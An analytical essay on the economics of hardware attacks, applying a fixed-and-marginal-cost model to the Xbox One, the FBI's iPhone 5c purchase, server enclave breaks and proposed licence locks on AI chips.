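A manufacturer may know which of an attacker's costs to raise and still decline to pay for the defence. *The Economics of Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2023) argues that vendors avoid such spending when the benefit goes mainly to others. If a chip is insecure, its users suffer most of the harm. Buyers also have trouble judging security, so they won't pay extra for it, but they notice when a secure chip is slower than a competitor's. In Hastings's experiments, the average user valued a 10% loss of performance at about $2 a day. A defence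 that slows a million users' devices by that much would therefore cost them about $2 million a day, far more than many one-time design improvements cost.

It can also be unclear which company should defend against an attack. Hastings gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in memory chips. The makers of the memory, the memory controller and the operating system could each defend against it, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others.

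The same pressures may affect server processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel's newer memory encryption lacks protections found in its earlier version for personal computers, but can cover one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Customers can measure that gain much more easily than the lost protection. Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. The choice also makes engineering sense, because data centres already pay for guards and locked rooms, and building the same protection into every processor would partly duplicate them. This argument is weaker when the attacker is the person with access to the machine.

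Hastings proposes that regulators require devices to use a minimum share of their resources, such as energy or processor time, for security. This would stop vendors from gaining an advantage by leaving defences out. But the rule is based on what the defender spends, and a vendor could comply with defences that add little to either the fixed attack cost F or the marginal cost c.

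## The model tested on three kinds of broken device

Three well-documented breaks provide a rough check of the formula n(v − c) − F. In March 2026 a researcher publicly defeated the deepest protection of Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console on sale since 2013. In March 2016 the FBI paid for a way into one iPhone 5c used by a gunman in the San Bernardino terror attack. In 2025 several teams used cheap equipment to break into the protected areas of server processors.

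Published accounts of these attacks rarely include wages or profits, so the assumed figures below are round numbers for illustration.

| | Xbox One | iPhone 5c | Server processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $300,000 (assumed) | $900,000 (reported price) | $361,000 (mostly assumed wages) |
| c | $150 (assumed) | Hours or weeks of mostly unattended work | Almost nothing while a stolen key stays valid |
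| v | Up to $600 | At least $900,000 to the FBI | Depends on what a false report gives access to |
| n | Any early console | 1 | Any number of false reports |
| Prediction | Profitable after 667 consoles at the highest v, never if v is below $150 | The FBI buys if it values the data above the price | Attacks pay where the attacker can hold the machine |
| Outcome | No public hardware break for 12 years | The FBI bought the method | Researchers succeeded, and some networks tightened their checks |

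### The Xbox One and its $600 target

Console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so Microsoft had to treat the owner of an Xbox One as a possible attacker. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen, one of the console's designers, said that pirates had modified every earlier console, whereas the Xbox One had lasted almost six years. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Chen told another conference that year that the design was meant to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

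In the formula, $600 is an estimate of v, the most an owner could expect to save through piracy. The target mainly constrains the marginal cost c, because a popular console has so many owners that almost any fixed cost F is small when divided among them.

Microsoft did not try to stop attackers from altering the silicon. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) write in *SoK* that this was because it judged that such an attack costs more than several games. According to 3mdeb, Chen also assumed that attackers would not spend thousands of dollars on the analysis tools that chipmakers use. But those tools are a fixed cost, which a workshop can spread over many consoles. Chen described a group that bought several Xbox consoles, studied the silicon layer by layer and worked out how to defeat a protection. The consoles were presumably an older model, since he regarded the Xbox One as uncracked.

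The attack that finally broke the Xbox One didn't alter the silicon, so it was of a kind that Microsoft had tried to prevent. Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented it as Bliss. Finding reliable settings took millions of trial runs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and with those settings the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but it affects only early consoles.

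These figures measure attempts rather than money. If each attempt took two seconds, three million would take about ten weeks of continuous running, which costs little. The main expense was probably a specialist's time. Eighteen months at $200,000 a year would make F $300,000. Each further console needs soldering, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*. With $50 of parts and two hours' work at $50 an hour, c would be $150.

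If v is $600, the break-even number is $300,000 / $450, or 667 consoles. Even if F were $3 million, it would be only 6,667. With these inputs, the model predicts a commercial attack years before 2026, so at least one input must be wrong.

The value of an attack this slow is the most doubtful figure. At two seconds an attempt, 10,000 attempts take about five and a half hours, and the attack would still not have succeeded on one console in twenty after almost 17 hours. A researcher studying the console's firmware needs only one success, but an owner who wants to play pirated games may need one every time the console starts, and would pay far less than $600 for that. TechSpot reports speculation that developers may turn Bliss into an add-on chip, but making it fast enough to sell would add to F.

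### Strong design or low value

Attackers also had less to gain from breaking the Xbox One than from breaking earlier consoles. Since 2016 Microsoft has offered a developer mode that lets owners install their own programs, including emulators that run games from older machines. Sony's PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One two to one, according to Kotaku, and commenters on Hacker News say most Xbox One games were available in better versions on PC. If these alternatives cut v from $600 to $200, the break-even number rises from 667 consoles to 6,000.

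Developer mode can't explain the first years, though, because it arrived at least two years after the console. It also doesn't let owners play pirated games, which were the basis of Chen's $600. An anonymous Hacker News commenter says the people who had broken the Xbox 360 very much wanted to attack its successor but were "outgunned", though this is hard to verify.

The design also reduced what an attacker could gain from a partial success. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version of the system software did not let an attacker run later updates or games. An attacker might therefore have had to incur much of F again after each update. The only critical code outside this arrangement was a small permanent program in the chip, which Microsoft had protected with particular care.

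The length of the delay depends on what counts as a break. Prado, in *Breaking the console*, notes that public work in 2024 had reached the kernel, the core of an operating system, on the Xbox One, which makes the delay about two years shorter for software than for hardware. The PlayStation 4 is a poor comparison for the same reason. Kotaku says it was jailbroken by 2016, but Chen still counted it as uncracked in 2019. Prado describes only software attacks on it, which Sony could patch, and knows of no widely documented break of its hardware protection.

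We can't tell from the delay alone how much each explanation contributed. In the search model, an attacker continues only while h × value exceeds k, so a tenfold drop in the monthly chance of success has the same effect as a tenfold drop in the value of the exploit. The dates help a little. Strong design is the better explanation for the years before developer mode, when the console was new and owners had no official way to run their own software. Low value probably mattered more later, as the console aged and owners had other ways to get what they wanted.

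Neither explanation applies much to Gaasedelen, whose reward did not depend on the price of games. Breaking a console may even earn more reputation the longer people have called it unhackable. Chen's $600 target gives no protection against that kind of attacker.

### One phone for $900,000

In the iPhone 5c case, the whole fixed cost fell on one device. The FBI seized the phone on 3 December 2015 but could not guess its passcode freely because ten wrong guesses might have erased the data. The US government went to court to make Apple help, then dropped the case when an outside company supplied a method. That company was Azimuth Security, which charged $900,000, according to 9to5Mac. Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* gives a range of $900,000 to $1.3 million.

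About six months later, the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov demonstrated a different way into the same model (*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, 2016). He used cheap parts from local distributors and no sophisticated equipment. AppleInsider's *Professor proves NAND mirroring attack thwarts iPhone 5c security protocols* reports that the hardware cost $100 and the work took four months.

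The FBI paid 9,000 times the price of that hardware, but much of the gap is labour. At $5,000 a month, the rate assumed earlier for Kuhn's work on the Dallas chip, Skorobogatov's four months cost $20,000. That puts F at about $20,000, and the FBI paid about 45 times as much. A commercial specialist might charge $25,000 a month, which would raise F to about $100,000 and reduce the ratio to nine.

Urgency accounts for some of the rest. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that a vendor had been working on a solution for many months and was almost 90% finished when an FBI unit chief began asking for help in February 2016. One of the unit's vendors came forward with a possible method on 16 March, and the FBI had the data by 28 March. Skorobogatov's project took four months, so if someone had started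 it on 11 February, it would have lasted until June. The FBI had also dismissed that approach. Its director, James Comey, said in March, "It doesn't work", according to Computerworld's *The FBI could have saved money with this iPhone 5c hack* (2016).

The FBI was also paying for a lower risk of failure. Azimuth's two specialists had tried their method on about a dozen phones of the same model. Nobody can replace a phone that holds unique evidence, so if the data were worth $1 million, each extra percentage point in the risk of failure would have had an expected cost of $10,000.

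The first company with a working method can charge what the customer will pay, whatever the work cost. It may also have failed projects to pay for. If each project costs $100,000 and only one in three succeeds, the successful one has to bring in $300,000 to cover the costs. The records don't show how much of the $900,000 was profit.

The marginal cost was small by comparison. Skorobogatov estimated that an automated version of his method would find a four-digit passcode in about ten hours and a six-digit one in less than two months. Most of that is machine time, so a longer passcode would have delayed the FBI much more than it would have increased the cost.

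Spread over 100 phones, the $900,000 would have come to $9,000 each. A Vice source described the tool as a "one-off", and there was little time to reuse it. According to Slashdot's *How the FBI Managed To Get Into the San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* (2021), the software's developers fixed one of the flaws the tool relied on within a month or two. Locked phones already in police storage may have kept the old software, so the tool could still have been useful for those.

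The model predicts that the FBI would buy if v was greater than F + c, and it did buy. This is a weak test, because the main evidence that the FBI valued the data that highly is that it paid $900,000. The phone held only information about work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018). That doesn't make the purchase a mistake, since a buyer has to decide based on expected value. A 10% chance of finding evidence worth $10 million would have justified spending up to $1 million.

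Opening the phone also had a drawback for the FBI, because it ended the lawsuit. A senior official told the inspector general that the bureau had seen the phone as "the poster child case" in its campaign for access to encrypted devices. The head of the unit that had been trying to open it was frustrated that the case against Apple could not continue. So v can differ between two parts of one organisation, even for the same break.

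### Reusable keys from server processors

Three 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments in server processors, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used equipment costing from under $50 to about $1,000. Chuang and colleagues showed with TEE.fail that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts, including outdated instruments never intended for such measurements. Some operators of systems that rely on these processors had argued that physical attacks needed a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

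F is much larger than the equipment price, because the team also had to reverse engineer parts of the system, write software and test the attack on real services. The poster has six authors. If each had worked on the attack for six months at $10,000 a month, wages would have come to $360,000, and the equipment would have been less than 0.3% of F. An attacker also needs a suitable server.

Signing a false attestation report with a stolen key costs almost nothing until someone revokes the key, after which the attacker has to steal another. If a new key costs R and lasts for m reports on average, then

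c = R/m + cost of signing one report

Suppose R is $5,000, including another processor. If the operator revokes each key after one false report, c is about $5,000. If the operator revokes it after 100 reports, c is $50, and after 10,000 it is 50 cents. To revoke a key, the operator must first detect its misuse, which is difficult because the false reports carry valid signatures. A key that appeared on many machines at once would be suspicious, but an attacker who uses it sparingly may avoid notice.

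The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which lets a customer check that a GPU is protecting the customer's data. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own, and ran work on an unprotected GPU while still passing the check. They did this by undermining the Intel processor's reports, without extracting a key from the GPU. The cost of deceiving an Nvidia customer may therefore depend on the weakest processor whose reports the customer relies on.

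The value of a false report depends on the service that accepts it. One of the team's targets was BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month. The team showed that a dishonest operator could profit from other people's transactions without detection. If that brought in $50,000 a month, the operator would recover an F of $361,000 in a little over seven months. Someone who copied the published attack for $15,000 would recover the money in nine days. On these figures, the model predicts that criminals would copy the attack. The team did not report an actual theft.

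AMD and Intel both say that physical attacks of this type are outside their threat models, the sets of attacks they try to stop. They rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. But BuilderNet and similar services use the same processors so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Many such networks let anyone join from any location, so an attacker can buy a server and tamper with it at home.

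By 2026, according to Chuang and colleagues, users of these processors seemed to have moved towards checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, and several blockchain projects were also introducing lists of approved processors. Both measures raise R. Intel and AMD still treat the attacks as out of scope.

### Failed and secret attacks

The amount spent on a successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking the device. One success can therefore disprove a claim that an attack is too expensive. Skorobogatov disproved such a claim about the iPhone 5c, and Chuang and colleagues disproved one about equipment that earlier research had priced at $170,000. The limit is only as reliable as the reported costs, which often leave out labour.

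No such case sets a lower limit on the time or money an attack needs. The Xbox One attack took twelve years and $300,000, but somebody might have found a cheaper one and kept quiet. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the latest consoles had no known vulnerabilities to modchips, the add-on chips that defeat a console's protection. Bliss appeared less than two years later. Their statement covered only publicly known vulnerabilities, and the flaw had been in the hardware since 2013.

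Failed attacks distort the record in another way. Suppose 100 teams each spend $200,000 attacking similar chips, and five succeed. Readers of the five resulting papers will put F at $200,000. But the 100 teams spent $20 million in total, or $4 million per success, which is closer to what a new attacker should expect to spend. If three of the five successful teams instead keep their methods secret, the public will know of only two breaks and will think the chips safer than they are.

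The iPhone case shows how easily such work stays hidden. The FBI unit responsible for the phone did not know that another unit's vendor had almost finished a way to unlock it. Reporters identified Azimuth only in 2021, five years after the purchase. Without the public lawsuit, there might be no record of the price.

The three devices are also unusual. The Xbox One attracted attention because it resisted attack for so long, the iPhone because the FBI paid so much, and the server processors because the equipment was so cheap. Averaging them would therefore reveal nothing useful about an ordinary chip. The three cases can show whether the formula describes a known attack sensibly, for example that F dominates when n is 1 and that a reusable key makes c very small. But the sample includes nobody who considered an attack and declined, or tried and failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often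 attackers who expect a profit invest.

A forecast made before the result is known would test the model better. In the Hacker News discussion of Bliss, one commenter predicted that Nintendo's Switch 2 console would still be uncracked in 2035, arguing that its design could keep out even motivated attackers. In October 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported a jailbreak of the console made with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, although limitations remained. One forecast by an anonymous commenter proves little about the model, but the jailbreak suggests that discovery costs from before such tools existed, including Skorobogatov's four months of work, may overestimate F today.

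## What the model says about governed AI chips

Somebody who unlocks a governed AI chip, making it work without the authorisation its controls require, usually wants computing power, whereas TV pirates sold access to channels and the FBI paid for the contents of one phone. This changes how the value of an attack depends on the number of devices, and it means the attacker may be able to get computing power without unlocking a chip.

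### Controls in December 2026

AI chips already contain some of the parts that such controls need, including firmware checks and signed reports. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Intel already sells licences that switch on extra functions in some of its chips.

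In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates software location checks as feasible in the near term. Off-switches, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development, so an AI chip that stops working when a regulator withholds a licence is further away.

The Chip Security Act, the US proposal on chip tracking, may not add any new protection to the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman expected the final text in December.

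The type of control determines what an attacker has to break. In a location check, servers in known places send the chip a challenge and work out from the delay in its reply how far away it can be. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who copied the chip's private key to another device could answer from an approved country while the smuggled chip worked normally somewhere else. Copying a key doesn't defeat a well-designed off-switch, because the attacker has to get the chip itself to compute.

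### What a fleet is worth

The formula n(v − c) − F assumes that every device is worth the same. That is roughly true of stolen payment cards but not of AI chips, because training a large model takes many chips working together. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in 56 days (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The same work would take more than six years on 50 such chips, even if the model fitted on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

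The model therefore needs V(n), the value of n unlocked chips used together, in place of nv:

gain = V(n) − F − cn

V(n) may stay low for the first thousand chips and then rise steeply once the attacker has enough for a serious training run.

The shape of V(n) depends on the attacker's plans. A workshop that unlocks chips for resale can supply many small customers, so its income is again roughly proportional to n until it floods the market. Someone who wants to steal the model stored on a protected chip may need to break only one. Better training methods could also make small groups of chips more useful by letting an attacker combine several of them instead of assembling one large cluster. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

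### What the alternatives cost

However valuable the computing power is, an attacker has no reason to pay more for it than it costs elsewhere. If A(n) is the cheapest other way to get the same computing power, then

most the attacker will pay = the smaller of V(n) and A(n)

One alternative for a Chinese company is to buy smuggled chips. In late November 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips cost $3 million to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, up from $2 million two months earlier. The same server sold for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites these prices from the Washington Post. Including its share of the server, each chip cost about $400,000 in Shenzhen and $70,000 in the United States.

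*倒卖B300*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports that Shenzhen quotes rose from 5.5 million to 7 million yuan per server in April (roughly $0.8 million to $1 million) to more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) by 10 October. The quotes do not show what buyers paid. One broker in the article spent two months looking for servers and buyers without completing a deal. A seller he met would sell one server only if the buyer also signed for eight more to be delivered later.

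Older chips are cheaper. Servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 tripled in price in China but still cost no more than $82,000 in June (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). A buyer could get 39 of them for the price of one B300 server at $3.2 million, though they would use far more space and power. The A100 also has no off-switch, and chips without one will remain useful for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing chips with built-in controls and replacing older ones in frontier AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

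Until recently, Chinese firms could also rent Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia and use them remotely (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). A US rule restricting this took effect on 19 November. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and that rental prices dipped. At an assumed $4 an hour, renting a chip continuously for three years costs about $105,000.

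Chinese companies can also buy chips legally. In 2026 the United States began to allow sales of the less powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, but its conditions on these sales have complicated approvals, and Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy. Chinese-made chips don't need US approval, but on top of the purchase price, a company that has built its software around Nvidia's chips may have to pay to rewrite much of it.

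The cheapest alternative may be to lie about who is using the chips. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars. One smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. If the company cost $5,000, that is about $2 a chip. A licensing system with equally weak identity checks would issue genuine licences to the wrong people, who would then have no need to attack the chips themselves.

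### An illustrative fleet

Suppose that finding a way to unlock a governed chip costs $50 million. Each attempt on a further chip costs $2,000, and one attempt in ten destroys a chip worth $30,000. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real product. The average attempt costs $2,000 plus $3,000 for destroyed chips, and nine in ten succeed, so

c = $5,000 / 0.9 = about $5,556

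| Working chips | Chips destroyed | Total cost of unlocking | Average per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | $50.6 million | $505,556 |
| 1,000 | 111 | $55.6 million | $55,556 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | $105.6 million | $10,556 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | $605.6 million | $6,056 |

The total doesn't include the price of the chips that survive, so the figures best fit an attacker who already owns them, such as a company whose licence has lapsed. Unlocking 100 chips costs more per chip than buying smuggled B300s, but unlocking 10,000 costs about a tenth of three years' rent at the assumed price. A $30,000 chip is less powerful than a B300, but even if it took three to match one, unlocking all three at that scale would cost about $32,000, compared with $400,000 for a smuggled B300.

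A buyer in Shenzhen who doesn't yet have any chips has to pay a smuggler first, because unlocking a chip doesn't get it past customs. Each destroyed chip would cost about $400,000 to replace, which raises the marginal cost, c, to $46,667. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $517 million, on top of $4 billion for the chips themselves. The lock would therefore add about 13% to the buyer's bill, which is less than Shenzhen prices rose between September and November. At such prices, the marginal cost would have to be in the hundreds of thousands of dollars to have much effect on smuggling.

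Export rules and chip locks can therefore work against each other. If an equally good legal alternative cost only $10,000 more per chip, the attacker in the example would have no reason to unlock 10,000 chips at $10,556 each. Each alternative a government closes raises the amount an attacker will pay for a working break. This doesn't make the export rules a mistake, but chip locks may need to be stronger once renting computing becomes difficult.

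The shape of V(n) can also help the defender. Suppose the attacker's project needs 10,000 chips and is worth $300 million, while a smaller fleet can do only routine work worth $5,000 a chip. If the attack succeeds in full, the attacker's net gain is about $194 million. If the manufacturer blocks the method after 5,000 chips, the attacker has spent $78 million on a fleet worth $25 million. Detection therefore hurts this attacker more than it hurts a card thief, who keeps whatever the earlier cards brought in.

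This example is also an exception to the rule that an attacker should stop when c exceeds the value of one more device. At first, each unlocked chip costs $5,556 and adds only $5,000 of value, but the attacker continues because the last few chips make the whole project possible.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would make the marginal attack cost much higher. Each chip would have thousands of independent security blocks spread among its ordinary circuits, instead of one lock. Each block controls a small but essential piece of logic and keeps a usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block disables its logic and the chip's calculations go wrong.

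To prevent anyone from reusing an old licence, each block generates a fresh random number that the next licence has to match. The blocks check licences with a public key, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main threat is a secret non-government project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious threat is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Attackers normally have the advantage of needing only one way in. Petrie argues that thousands of locks reverse this advantage, because to use the chip an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control.

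Petrie doesn't estimate the cost of an attack, but the design has to make it exceed the attacker's $1 billion budget. Suppose the attacker spends $200 million on finding a method, leaving $80,000 for each of 10,000 chips. If each chip has 10,000 blocks and the attacker has to bypass 5,000 of them, the budget is too small if each bypass costs more than $16.

Reliability could be an even greater obstacle. If each bypass has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, a chip has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 of them (0.999^5,000). The attacker would ruin about 148 chips for each one unlocked, losing more than $4 million if each is worth $30,000. At 99.99% reliability, about 61% of chips would survive. These figures assume that failures are independent and that any one makes the chip useless. Chipmakers already sell processors with faulty sections switched off, so an attacker might be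 able to work around some of the damage.

All of this applies to attacks that deal with the blocks one at a time. If every block has the same design, one logical flaw could open them all, and the marginal cost would drop to that of running software. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. A thief could also steal the private key that signs the licences and issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. To counter this, Petrie proposes requiring several parties to use the key together and giving different batches of chips different keys. Breaking the system could still cost only as much as corrupting those parties, however many blocks the chip contains.

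Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit, but blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5% of the H100's transistors. The reliability of a bypass is a larger uncertainty. The whole calculation depends on it, and it is unknown because nobody has built and attacked such a chip.

### Short lives and varied designs

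An attacker also has to finish while the chips are still useful. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that an AI accelerator lasts around three years, or two if owners upgrade with each generation. If an attacker needs a year to find a method and six months to apply it, only half of a three-year life remains. At the assumed rent of $4 an hour, the computing power left in each chip is then worth about $53,000, compared with $105,000 over the full three years.

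The next chip generation may force the attacker to start again. O'Gara and colleagues assume that manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new design. But a manufacturer can't deliberately fix a flaw that an attacker has kept secret, and if it copies the flawed circuit into the next chip, F covers both generations.

Export controls also weaken the argument based on chips' short lives. A US company replaces its old chips because it can buy better ones, but a buyer without that option may keep using old chips. The tripling of A100 prices suggests that five-year-old hardware can become more valuable when newer chips are hard to get.

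O'Gara and colleagues also recommend varied chip designs, so that one successful attack compromises only a fraction of the chips in use. Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example are divided equally among four designs that need separate $50 million attacks. The total cost rises from $105.6 million to $255.6 million, and the average cost per chip from $10,556 to $25,556. Costs rise this much only if the attacker needs all four types, because an attacker who can get 10,000 chips of one type pays F only once.

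### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do and what would stop them. Companies want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules and would mostly look for weak firmware or flaws in the licence check. Well-funded non-state groups in countries that tolerate them could also make selective physical attacks. Nation states, with specialised semiconductor laboratories, could alter individual chips or study a design in full.

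Ansari argues that for companies and non-state groups, protection only has to make breaking the rules more expensive than following them. The model compares the attack cost per chip, F/n + c, with the cost of compliance. If a licence cost a company $2,000 a chip, the $10,556 attack would be pointless. If the authority refused to grant a licence at any price, the company would compare the cost of the attack with that of rented or smuggled chips, and the same protection might fail.

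Ansari considers it economically implausible for states to alter thousands of chips one by one and sees a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture as the more serious threat. In the illustrative fleet, the cost of altering chips individually depends heavily on c. At $5,556 a chip, altering 10,000 chips would cost a government about as much as 33 smuggled B300 servers, but at $4 million a chip it would cost $40 billion. Ansari gives no figure for c, so the claim is plausible for a design like Petrie's but unproven for a chip with a single lock.

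An attacker who added a weakness at the factory would pay once to corrupt the design, and every chip would leave the production line already compromised. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

### When evidence of tampering is enough

A lock has to hold even when its owner attacks it openly. Verifying compliance alone is easier, because a country that wants to appear compliant has to avoid being caught. Petrie and Aarne use this distinction in their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which combines a processor that checks how an AI chip is being used with a secure enclosure around the hardware.

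They argue that for verification the enclosure needs only tamper evidence, provided that nobody could alter a large number of devices unnoticed. If the system also has to enforce rules on future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets through, because a country that has decided to break a treaty openly doesn't care what inspectors find.

Random inspection makes evidence effective against large fleets. If a share a of the chips has visible signs of tampering and inspectors examine s of them, then

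chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − a)ˢ

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and altered 10,000. Inspecting 50 at random gives a 99.5% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Even if inspectors overlook half of the altered chips they examine, the chance is about 92%. But if the country has altered only 100 chips, the same 50 inspections have about a 5% chance of finding one. Random inspection suits enforcing rules on large-scale training, where small violations matter less, but not protecting a secret that a thief could extract from a single device.

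The sample has to be random, and the list of chips has to be complete. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner might report a few altered devices as lost. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, which would let a company remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. With enough notice, the company could reduce the chance of finding an altered chip to zero, however good the seals are.

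A self-destructing enclosure can also destroy a chip by mistake, whereas an inspector who misreads a seal can examine the chip again. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, the owner of 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each would lose $3 million a year.

### Does a state care about cost?

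The break-even number seems irrelevant to a government, the attacker that designers fear most. A government that needs ten chips can pay $50 million to unlock them, and it never has to recover the money from customers.

A government has limited resources. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state in open breach of a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to search for flaws. Two thousand experts at $200,000 a year each would cost $400 million annually. The experts would be harder to spare than the money, since many could otherwise be designing the country's own chips. A secret operation might involve hundreds of people, and each additional person makes a leak more likely.

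Governments also have deadlines. In the example, getting 10,000 working chips takes about 11,100 attempts. If each attempt occupies a specialised workstation for a day, 20 workstations would need about a year and a half, or half the chips' useful life. One hundred workstations would finish in under four months, but the state would first have to obtain the machines and train operators.

States can use the same alternatives as companies. In October 2026, B300s were found in the network of a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The article doesn't show that the Chinese government ordered the purchase. Still, a government that can get smuggled or domestic chips has less reason to put money and experts into unlocking governed ones. Petrie and Aarne set a matching standard for flexHEG, which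 is that breaking the rules should cost most actors more than they gain from it in most circumstances.

This reply fails when the strategic value is large enough. Suppose a government believes that 10,000 more chips would give it a military advantage worth $100 billion. Even if F rose a hundredfold, from $50 million to $5 billion, it would equal only 5% of that value. The government might still choose an alternative to attacking, but if no alternative can deliver in time, no plausible F will deter it.

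The marginal cost can still limit such a state, mainly through the supply of chips. If nine in ten attempts destroyed the chip, the state would need 100,000 chips to get 10,000 working ones, and it might be unable to obtain them at any price. If each bypass succeeded 99.9% of the time, Petrie's design would require about 1.5 million chips to get the same number of working ones. Delay can also limit the state, because a fleet that starts working two years late may miss the period when it would have been decisive.

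The risk of detection restrains a state that wants to hide what it is doing, since discovery could lead to sanctions or prompt its rivals to abandon the same limits. It has much less effect on a state that has already left the agreement. Defence against an open attack depends on how many chips each successful attack uses up and how long it takes. A software flaw that unlocks every chip would remove both obstacles, so a design meant to resist states has to make such a flaw very hard to find, even though it can't deter them from looking by making the search expensive.

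## How to estimate the two costs and put them in a rating

The values of F and c in the AI-chip examples were invented, because AI chips that stop working without a licence are not yet on sale. When they are, buyers and regulators will need real estimates. A laboratory can attack the chip and record how long it takes, an analyst can add up the price of the labour and equipment an attack needs, or the manufacturer can offer a reward to anyone who breaks the chip.

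### Timed laboratory attacks

Certification laboratories have limited time to attack a chip. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip to take about three person-months, and says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for chips in connected devices, also uses fixed-time evaluations.

The manufacturer may give evaluators design documents and "open samples", which are special chips that let them run their own software or switch off some protections. Most criminals lack this help, so F looks lower than it would be for an outsider. To correct for this, ENISA has evaluators score the attack twice. One score covers the attack as they performed it, with extra points for the difficulty of getting open samples. The other estimates what an attacker without open samples would need. The rating normally uses the lower score.

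Outsiders can sometimes find a substitute for open samples. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) first studied a cheap programmable card with a similar chip to the one in the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts, and then attacked the YubiKey's chip. *sec-certs* (2023) describes how the researchers who broke Google's Titan login key found suitable practice cards by reading public certification reports.

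The schedule, on the other hand, makes chips look stronger than they are. If a search has a 5% chance of success each month, a breakable chip will pass a three-month test 86% of the time. Evaluators who recover part of a key can estimate how long the rest would take, but they can't do this for a flaw they haven't noticed. Roche's project took two years. By then the flaw it found had existed for 14 years, and the affected products had gone through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels.

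If each of those 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5%, or the laboratories used similar methods and tended to miss the same flaws. In both cases, the number of certificates was a poor guide to F.

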